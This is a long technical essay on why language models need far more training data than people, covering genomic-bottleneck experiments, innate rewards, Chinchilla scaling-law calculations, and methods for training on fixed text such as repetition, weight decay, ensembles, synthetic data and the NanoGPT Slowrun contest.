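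AI researchers have already used one such rule successfully. Convolutional networks, modeled partly on the visual cortex, apply the same small filter everywhere in an image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a 28-by-28 image in 676 places. Because all these places share the filter's nine weights, the network can use an example of a feature in one place to learn to detect it everywhere. With a separate filter for each place, it would have to learn 6,084 weights and would need examples of the feature in every place.

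Artificial networks have to learn in training what animals get from both evolution and experience, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for that training as "supervised learning". On that view, comparing a child's data with a language model's leaves out most of the child's data, which comes from the lives of the quadrillions of animals that natural selection worked on.

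Zador's evidence is much stronger for animals than for the abilities that define AGI. People can't have evolved instincts for writing software or reading contracts, so instinct can't explain why they learn these skills from so little data. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, with perhaps the longest period of learning of any animal. He expects the step from a mouse to a human to be small, and he wrote in 2019 that AI could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since become very good at both without first acquiring the instincts of a mouse. These objections weaken his argument about scaffolding less than his argument about instincts, because a scaffold could speed up learning even for tasks our ancestors never faced.

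### Experiments with an artificial genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and three colleagues later tested how much skill can pass through a small genome. They used one neural network as the genome and a much larger one as the brain. The small network takes labels for two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all the connections in the large network.

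To find a good genome, the researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the small network to build a new large one. They then repeated the cycle. The table gives the accuracy of the final large network before it had learned anything itself. Guessing would score about 10 percent on both image tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at birth | Accuracy after ordinary training |
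|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Networks compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing the video game BeamRider almost as well as trained networks. A network that controlled a simulated running cheetah also started near its trained level, but it was compressed only 4.9-fold.

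A small genome can therefore hold a skill whose full wiring is hundreds or thousands of times larger. Some of the compression is easy because these networks contain many parameters they don't need. Standard pruning methods can remove 90 percent of a network's parameters with little loss. The skill still required data, since the search for the digit genome used 500 rounds of 10,000 images each. Those 5 million presentations, about four times as many as ordinary training used, are the reason the newborn network needs no examples of its own.

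The genome gave networks a head start on the colour photographs but did not make them better at learning, which is disappointing and matters more for data efficiency. These networks performed better at first, then improved at the same pace as a randomly initialised network that had reached the same level.

Results on related tasks were mixed. A genome for photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes over the data to one. Copying all the uncompressed weights gave the same speedup but required 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the genome beat direct copying, reaching 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. The cheetah's genome also helped it adapt when the researchers raised gravity by half, apparently because compression had removed odd tricks such as sliding along on its chin.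 But a network given a genome for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a blank one.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built networks from repeated modules and had a tiny network generate the connections between them. One task was to report whether the last n binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some limit. A chain of 39 modules with 80 neurons each has about 240,000 connection weights between modules. The generator has three layers of 16 neurons, and the number of parameters it needs barely grows as the task gets harder. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their connections. The method greatly reduces the number of trained parameters, but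 Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency as task difficulty per parameter, not by how many examples training required.

The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* suggests that a genomic bottleneck could let networks learn from far less data. These experiments give only weak support for that, because they mostly passed on compressed results of learning, while the large savings should come from passing on a better way to learn. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) takes the second approach, applying the bottleneck to the rules by which a network's connections change during its lifetime. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest searching for wiring and learning rules together as a possible next step.

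Language models also provide some evidence that a short recipe can improve later learning. A critic of Byrnes, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a language model first trained on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns. Simple random rules generated the patterns, and the model had to infer each rule from what it had seen so far. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. The program that generates the patterns is tiny and contains no facts about the world, so this is a case of a compact prior saving data, although a factor of 1.6 is very small next to a gap of 100,000.

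### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, thinks people have paid too little attention to the brain's loss functions. He told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple loss functions, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many complicated ones for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development. The genome would then hold something like a curriculum that specifies what each part of the brain should learn and when, while the contents would come from experience.

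A difficulty for this idea is that people need to care about things that didn't exist when their brains evolved. A scientist may feel ashamed of misdescribing a colleague's theory on a podcast, though the genome contains no information about podcasts. Marblestone takes his answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. The steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus, has innate reactions and its own crude senses. It can make a person flinch at something small and dark that moves quickly towards the body. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a detailed model of the world, and some of its neurons learn to predict the flinch.

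Those predictors can draw on everything the person has learned. After some experience with spiders, they respond when a friend says "there's a spider on your back", even though the primitive visual system has detected nothing. The genome therefore needs to encode only a short, crude rule, which becomes attached to the sophisticated concept of a spider that the cortex has learned.

Marblestone calls his proposal a "personal hunch", and nobody has shown that rewards explain much of the human advantage. The best evidence comes from agents rewarded for curiosity. Game-playing agents used to fail at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things right before scoring a point. A reward for reaching unfamiliar situations helped an agent called Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. This shows that an extra reward, simple enough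 to write down, can make a hard task learnable, but not that the agent learned from as little play as a human would need.

Byrnes himself seems to doubt that rewards matter much for data efficiency. He attributes most of the gap between brains and language models to an undiscovered form of reinforcement learning in which the brain plans with a learned model of the world. Rewards matter in his work mainly because they would determine an AI's goals.

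### A recipe to find or a search to repeat

If Byrnes is right, the most important thing people inherit is a compact learning method, and discovering it could make most of the data unnecessary. People can learn algebra and programming, which evolution never selected for, and this is a good reason to think that some general method accounts for much of human learning. Experiments that strip familiar cues from video games suggest that people also rely heavily on assumptions about objects and gravity, though the experiments can't separate inherited assumptions from those learned in childhood. A short list of such assumptions might be enough, and designers of puzzle tests for AI have tried to write one.

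In Zador's or Marblestone's view, the inheritance could be a longer list of wiring rules and rewards. Curiosity is probably simple enough to reinvent. The critic of Byrnes expects that the more specialised human drives would have to be relearned, using some compute, because they took hundreds of millions of years of selection, with each lifetime counting as one trial.

We can also infer little from a recipe's length about how much computation it takes to find it. Trying every possible 100-bit program is already infeasible, and the human recipe may run to millions or billions of bits. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, the scenario in which developers have to repeat evolution's whole search requires by far the most compute. But engineers can search more efficiently than evolution by following gradients, as Shuvaev and colleagues did, or by copying what they find in brains, as the inventors of convolutional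 networks did. Zador and Marblestone both want better maps of the brain partly for this reason. Researchers might need only a few decades to find a recipe that took evolution half a billion years, though we can't infer that from the genome's size.

AI developers can also copy all of one model's trained weights into the next, an option evolution lacked. An animal can pass on only what fits in its genome, so each generation has to relearn most things. The copied weights contain thousands of times more information than a human parent passes on. If nobody finds the compact recipe, machines could still inherit what earlier machines learned, and mainly the first would have to learn it from data.

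## How much data a larger model saves under the Chinchilla scaling law

Scaling laws imply that making networks 10 to 100 times larger would save far too little data to reach human data efficiency. Size is another possible explanation for the data gap because larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any artificial network if each synapse counts as a parameter. Dwarkesh puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the brain has 100 trillion synapses, about twenty times as many.

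### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in both size and data, so each doubling of either multiplied the loss by a fixed factor (0.95 for parameters, if nothing else limited the model). Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Several later models had hundreds of billions of parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

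Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and, unlike Kaplan's team, recommended increasing model size and data at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute. Hoffmann's team thought Kaplan's had underrated data because it gave runs of every length the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter adjustments shrink during training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later explanations for the disagreement, such as Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary, and finds Hoffmann's recommendation robust.

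Their law for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. I will call these the size term and the data term.

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a figure, and refitted the formula. Most of the error came from rounding β to 0.28. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The table gives the unrounded originals and the corrected values.

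| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply that a large model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

### An infinitely large model

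Suppose a model has infinitely many parameters. Its size term is zero, so it can reach the same loss as an ordinary model with a larger data term, which means less data. Let r be the ordinary model's size term divided by its data term. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + r, and since it shrinks with the power β of the data, the data can fall by a factor of

(1 + r)^(1/β)

For a compute-optimal model, r = β/α. Adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the size term by about α percent, and removing 1 percent of the tokens raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split these two changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term.

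The data saving is a factor of 8.5 with Hoffmann's constants (r = 0.84) and 7.1 with the corrected constants (r = 1.05). Dwarkesh, who first made this argument in his essay on data, gives a similar figure of about 10.

Under the corrected law, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97, of which 0.081 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. An infinitely large model would reach the same loss with 188 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. A model the size of the brain, with 100 trillion parameters, would need 211 billion, so it would get nearly all of the possible saving. It would use 6.6 times less data than Chinchilla, but training it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 200 times Chinchilla's compute. Its training data would still be about a thousand times Dwarkesh's figure of 200 million tokens for a person.

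This is compatible with Kaplan's finding that larger models need fewer examples. Many of his models were tiny, and almost all of a tiny model's avoidable loss comes from its small size. In a compute-optimal model, only about half of the avoidable loss comes from size, so making the model bigger can remove only that half.

The saving is larger for an over-trained model, which is trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the saving is a factor of 55 with the original paper's rounded constants, 78 with the unrounded ones and 166 with the corrected ones. The figures differ so much because, at 15 trillion tokens, a small change in the exponent β greatly changes the data term.

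Most of this larger saving comes from undoing the over-training. Under the corrected law, a model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss on 645 billion tokens, with 23 times less data and 5.5 times less compute. Making that model infinitely large would reduce the data by only the usual factor of 7.1, to 90 billion tokens, which is still about 450 times as much as a person gets.

The corrected law predicts that an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of 3.73. A loss of L is equivalent to guessing among e^L equally likely tokens, which is about 42 tokens for this model and 7 for Chinchilla. The comparison is rough because the law comes from training runs on at least 5 billion tokens.

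Dwarkesh concludes that people are on a "different scaling curve altogether". I think he is right that size can't explain the gap for the kind of training Hoffmann and colleagues measured, but there are several objections to extending the result to people.

### Does the conclusion depend on the formula?

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it assumes that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much data the model is trained on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) give good evidence against this assumption in *Skaling*, which analyses 404 training runs by another team and 134 of their own. The additive law was off by several percent for models that were very large or very small for their data, but accurate in between. A brain-sized network trained on only as much text as a person encounters would be an extreme case of a model that is large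 for its data.

Their replacement raises the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

In their two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, whereas the additive law has k = 1. The lower k changes the predicted losses considerably but does not strengthen the argument from size. Two models with the same loss have the same sum inside the brackets whatever k is, so the formula for the saving is unchanged and depends only on the fitted α and β. With their fitted constants, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of 7.7 on the other team's runs and only 2.7 on their own.

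Training on different data does not increase the saving either. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the additive law to 117 models trained on program code, and its constants give a saving of a factor of 5. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the true values of α and β are both one third for current language models, which would make the saving a factor of exactly 8.

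| Law | α | β | Data saved by infinite size, starting from compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 0.333 | 8.0 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.298 | 5.0 times |
| Videau and colleagues, other team's runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

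A more serious objection is that Hoffmann's models were trained on each token only once, so more data also meant more parameter updates, and the fit can't separate their effects. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the data term reflects a limited number of updates as well as a limited sample of text. Liu and Gore suggest that once the text is varied enough, performance is limited by the number of updates. If so, a learner that made more updates on the same text could do better than the law predicts. The infinite-size calculation therefore puts a limit on the gain from making the model larger, but not on the gain from other uses of compute, such as training on the same text repeatedly.

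Loss on web text is also a poor measure of what people can do. Much of the loss comes from arbitrary details that no person could guess. Models as small as those in BabyLM predict web text badly by Chinchilla's standards, yet the best BabyLM model came close to people on common grammar. But the BabyLM models were much weaker in other areas, so a better measure would change the size of the gap without eliminating it.

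The calculation already allows infinitely many parameters, so its result is the same whether a synapse is worth a thousand parameters or a tenth of one. Some people object that a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, but this matters only if synapses learn in a way that parameters don't. In that case the brain has a different learning method, which is what Dwarkesh concludes anyway.

### What a different curve would mean

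A better learner could have a smaller constant B or a larger exponent β. Reducing B saves the same factor of data at every level of loss. With the corrected β, cutting B to about a twelfth would save a factor of 1,000. Raising β saves a larger factor the lower the target loss. To reduce the data term tenfold, a learner with the corrected exponent of 0.37 needs about 540 times as much data, while one with an exponent of 0.5 needs 100 times as much.

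Whether a better method could change the exponent depends on why loss follows a power law, and researchers disagree about the reason.

One family of theories explains the exponent by the dimension of the data. These theories treat each example as a point in a space with d independent directions of variation. The learner estimates the right answer between examples, so its error depends on the distance to the nearest ones. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. If the error falls with the square of the distance, the exponent is 2/d, or one third when d is six. Sharma and Kaplan worked out a theory of this kind in 2020.

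In such theories, as Liu and Gore describe them, the exponent depends on the data and not on the architecture. I doubt this rules out a better exponent, because a learner that discovers that only four of the six directions matter is in effect learning from four-dimensional data, and its exponent rises to a half. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that real exponents can depend on how developers pre-process the data and on whether the network learns its own features, as we would expect if a learner could reduce the dimension.

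The other explanation, proposed by Michaud and colleagues in 2023, is that language requires a huge number of separate skills, some far more common than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful in a share of the text proportional to 1/k^1.5, and the learner needs the same number of examples to learn any skill. To learn 100 times as many skills, it must learn ones that are 1,000 times rarer, so it needs 1,000 times as much text. The skills it still lacks are then useful in a tenth as much of the text, so the avoidable loss falls tenfold. Since 10 is the cube root of 1,000, the exponent is one third.

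In this theory, a quicker learner has a better constant but the same exponent. A learner that needed a tenth as many examples of each skill would need a tenth of the text to reach any given loss. This could still explain the human advantage, if people learn from one example what a network learns from a thousand. The theory also assumes that each skill has to be learned separately, so it would not apply to a learner that could work out rare skills from common ones.

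There is evidence that neither theory fully explains scaling laws. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks to predict random walks on graphs. The data had no power-law correlations, but the loss still followed a power law. They also found that the data exponent fell steadily as they moved from simple word-pair statistics towards real language.

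### Choosing the data

The skills theory suggests that changing the training text could improve the exponent. Most of a random corpus repeats skills the model already has. If the text included only passages that teach the next missing skill, learning 100 times as many skills would take 100 times as much text. In the example above, the exponent would rise from one third to one half.

Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that data selection can beat power-law scaling in theory and in practice, according to a summary in Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The 2022 experiments were on image recognition, so they don't show how much selection would save for a language model. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) suggests, as a direction for future work, that discarding common material or ordering the examples well could improve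 scaling exponents.

Counting only the selected examples leaves out the work of selecting them. Selection requires a larger pool of examples and a way to judge what the model still lacks, which usually means running a model over the whole pool. It can therefore reduce the data a model trains on while adding compute elsewhere. Selection might still be part of the human advantage, because a child who asks a question chooses the next example without first reading a large corpus.

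### Recent attempts to predict and change the exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent from measurements of the text itself. A model can use a word n places back only if it has trained on enough text to distinguish a real connection at that distance from coincidence. The connections weaken with distance, roughly as n^−c, while the random noise in the measured statistics shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the amount of text. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)). Uncertainty about the next word falls as n^−g when the model uses the previous n words, so the predicted data exponent is g/(2c). They measured g and c for simple children's stories and for Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched the results of training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

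The prediction assumes that the learner quickly makes good use of everything within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and methods based on counting word sequences to fail at this, and so to have worse exponents. Their theory gives less reason to think another method could beat the transformer. But it assumes that the learner has to discover from the corpus which distant words matter. A learner that already knew this from a good prior would not need enough data to discover it.

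Liu and Gore think the exponents depend little on the text. In their account, the last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities, slows progress as the model becomes confident, in a way that fixes the exponent for training time at one third. The data exponent is then also about one third, as long as the model keeps reading new text. This agrees with the corrected Chinchilla fit, but the exponent predicted from text statistics is only 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that those lower values apply early in training and theirs applies later. If they are right, changing the architecture should mostly change the constants, unless it changes this mechanism.

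Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that architecture can change the exponent, though they studied the exponent for compute. Researchers had seen a few such cases before, such as when transformers replaced an older type of network. The paper's most successful method starts training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so they don't need the extra layers early in training.

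The growing network needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chen and colleagues project that it would need 2.7 times less at 10²⁵ FLOP. They also claim that a 7.4-billion-parameter model used about 20 times less compute to match a version of GPT-3. Most of that saving comes from other improvements since 2020, because the new architecture accounts for only a factor of 1.8.

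The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so a small error in the exponent would matter. Even if the projection holds and the saving is split equally between model size and data, the model would need only about 1.6 times less text.

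## Training language models on a fixed amount of text

The Chinchilla law does not show how much a developer could gain by using more compute on the same text. This question is becoming practical because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. At those rates, the compute available for each token of web text almost quadruples every year.

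### When human text might run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Its 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), makes a single forecast for all usable text. It cites evidence that well-filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections do.

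Villalobos and colleagues estimate the amount of text on the web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then make two adjustments that roughly cancel out. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth keeping once duplicates are gone, but a model can usefully train on the text that is kept several times, which they count as three to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same work, puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

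In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 330 trillion tokens in 2028, the forecast's median year for running out of text. The forecast range is 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers over-train their models. The same growth rate would give 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but the largest published corpora hold about 40 trillion, some of them synthetic. Growth may have slowed a little, though the companies with the largest training runs don't publish their figures.

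A compute-optimal training run on the whole stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, fifty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At recent growth rates, developers would reach that scale in two to four years. The forecast already accounts for training repeatedly on high-quality text, so ordinary repetition would not delay that date further.

### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on the same text, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and training runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For up to about four passes, repeating the text was nearly as good as training on the same number of fresh tokens. After that, each pass helped less. A developer can therefore use about a quarter as much text, but the compute stays the same because the model still processes as many tokens.

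Kim and colleagues found that when they trained a model with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens too many times, its loss on unseen text began to rise. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The formula that Muennighoff's team fitted implies that another pass never hurts, but before fitting it the team removed most of the runs that overfitted.

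Diffusion language models benefit from many more passes over the same text than standard models do. A standard model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so every pass over a sentence repeats the same task. A diffusion model restores a different random selection of hidden tokens each time, so one sentence can provide many tasks. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues found that repeating the data remained useful to diffusion models for about 100 passes. Standard models were still better when compute was limited, and the diffusion models overtook them only after many passes. This may be why BabyLM's diffusion model, which was allowed only about ten passes, did worse than GPT-BERT.

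### Weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay prevents much of the overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep increasing it. The researchers gave every model the same 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models did best with about thirty times the usual weight decay. With that change, larger models were always better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary method would have done with 2.09 times as much text. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raises this factor only to 2.29.

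The researchers saved more with ensembles. They trained several copies of a model, which differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than a single model of any size was projected to do. A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li could explain this. If the data contain several clues to the same answer, one network tends to learn only one of them, while networks with different starting points learn different ones.

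The best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the amount of text needed by a factor of 3.75. If each model made sixteen passes over the text, as the paper's rule of thumb suggests, training the ensemble took eighty times as much compute as training one of the models for a single pass. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models.

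The savings were similar on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted data exponents for ordinary training, heavy weight decay and ensembles were nearly the same, at 0.23 to 0.24. These methods therefore seem to improve the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent, so the savings would be the same factor at any scale. Kim and colleagues expect their fits to be noisy, and frontier corpora are about 20,000 times larger than the largest one they tested.

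They report a larger saving, 17.5-fold, for further training of Llama 3.2 3B, an existing Meta model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The comparison favours the ensemble because the single model was trained with its original settings. With 4 billion training tokens, updating the parameters after fewer examples was enough alone to raise the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

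### Making more training material

In 2025 Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which uses a corpus to generate more text. The team first used an outside model to find pairs of similar documents in the corpus. They then trained a generator to write one document of each pair from the other, had it write new documents based on the rest of the corpus, and mixed these into the training text. Ordinary training treats documents as unrelated, whereas this method lets a model learn what two documents about the same idea have in common. Because the generator learns from the corpus itself, the method gets little help from outside data, unlike the BabyLM entries that used text from a much larger language model.

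Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion training tokens. With the same number of training tokens, these models beat ones that reread the corpus. On question answering, they got up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having about 6 times more real text. Finding the pairs, training the generator and writing the new documents take compute beyond the main training run.

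*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the grid-pattern experiment described earlier, in which a short first stage of training on moving patterns helped models learn from text up to 1.6 times as fast. The researchers used a standard compression program as a rough measure of complexity and left out patterns that were trivial or close to random noise. The models had 400 million to 3 billion parameters and then trained on a compute-optimal amount of text, about 8 billion to 60 billion tokens at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. They became up to 6 percent better at predicting text than models trained without the patterns. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. The models had probably learned to infer a rule from earlier tokens and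 apply it to later ones.

This kind of preliminary training is not always reliable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in several languages, including Czech and Albanian, each run three times. Whether the extra stage helped depended on the language and the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. In some cases, one run improved while another with the same design did not.

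### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to get the lowest loss on unseen text after training on 100 million tokens. That is about 75 million words, close to what a child hears in thirteen years. Some tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip. The unlimited track allows up to 64 of these chips for a week.

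*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) set the latest published record, a loss of 2.987, in June 2026. The team trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model while repeatedly raising and lowering its learning rate, and saved a copy each time the rate reached its lowest point. Raising the rate again pushed the model towards a different solution, so the copies made different mistakes. Each new copy also learned to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible next token. The team then combined the copies' predictions, using a small held-out sample of text to set each copy's weight. The record took five such runs, with 480 saved copies and 960 passes over the corpus in total.

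Mandal and colleagues express a loss as a data saving by working out how much text a reference model, nanochat, would need to reach the same loss. The table shows their conversion for several results on the same 100 million tokens.

| Result | Loss | Text nanochat would need | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.8-billion-parameter model, one pass | 3.802 | 230 million tokens | 2.3 times |
| One 1.8-billion-parameter model, four passes | 3.365 | 400 million | 4.0 times |
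| One-hour record, April 2026 | 3.195 | 610 million | 6.1 times |
| Two-hour record, May 2026 | 3.144 | 750 million | 7.5 times |
| Unlimited record, April 2026 (68 hours on 32 GPUs) | 3.001 | 1.21 billion | 12.1 times |
| Unlimited record, June 2026 (960 passes) | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 12.9 times |

In the first row, a single ordinary pass by the Q Labs model already saves a factor of 2.3, so part of the headline 12.9 comes from using a better network than the reference. If that advantage stayed the same with more text, everything after the first pass would save a factor of about 5.6, close to the 5.17 that Kim and colleagues extrapolated.

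Returns also diminish quickly. The unlimited record in April used more than 250 times as much computing time as the one-hour record but only doubled the saving.

The winning model is still weak. It scored 49 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing would get about 25 percent. Nanochat scored 53 percent after training on 2 billion tokens.

### Do the savings multiply?

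| Method | Real text in the experiments | Data saving | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading, up to four passes | Up to hundreds of billions of tokens | Nearly 4 times | About the same as reading that many fresh tokens |
| Heavy weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 times | A much larger model and about eight passes |
| Heavy weight decay with an ensemble of five | 200 million | 3.75 times | About 80 single passes by one member |
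| Diffusion models | Under 1 billion | Varies with the number of passes | Up to about 100 useful passes |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 1 trillion in the training runs | Perhaps 6 times | Extra work to find pairs and write documents |
| Training on grid patterns first | About 8 billion to 60 billion | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Lower by almost the same factor |
| Slowrun record | 100 million | 12.9 times | 960 passes, with extra work on each token |

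Multiplying every row would count the same savings several times, because the Slowrun record already includes rereading, heavy weight decay and an ensemble. Only the grid patterns and the synthetic documents are clearly missing from it. If both worked just as well when added to the record, the total would be 12.9 × 1.6 × 6, or about 124.

This estimate is probably too high, because methods that extract more from the same text tend to overlap. Mandal and colleagues report that learning from the previous copy improves each new one but also makes the copies more alike, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Without this step, the saving in their 256-pass run would fall from 12.0 to about 10.8. A cautious estimate for all the methods together is a factor of 5 to 120.

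DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 248,000 times as much language as a child hears by age 13. Even if these savings applied in full to a model of that size, it would still need between 2,000 and 50,000 times as much as the child. Q Labs says it is an open question how its methods will behave at larger scale, so the savings may be smaller.

### What the savings cost in compute

Some methods save both data and compute. The grid patterns do, because they add only 164 million tokens and replace billions of text tokens. The Slowrun's one-hour track is also good evidence that better methods can save data with little extra compute. Between 26 February and 26 April 2026, the record's data saving rose from 3.9 to 6.1, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. The improvements included shuffling the text before each pass and averaging recent versions of the parameters.

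The methods that save the most data use far more compute than training on the extra data would. The June Slowrun record processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match what nanochat could do with 1.3 billion. The network also ran ten of its thirty layers five times for each token, which more than doubled the compute per token.

The full recipe would take an infeasible amount of compute at frontier scale. It uses 18 parameters per token in the corpus, so a model trained on DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would need about 600 trillion parameters. Training it for 960 passes would take more than 10³² FLOP, over 100,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A developer would use a greatly scaled-down version, or reserve the method for subjects where text is scarce.

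Methods that use extra compute to make up for limited data are becoming more efficient. Mandal and colleagues matched an earlier 256-pass ensemble with 56 passes. This is 4.6 times fewer passes, but each one takes more compute, so the total compute fell by a factor closer to three.

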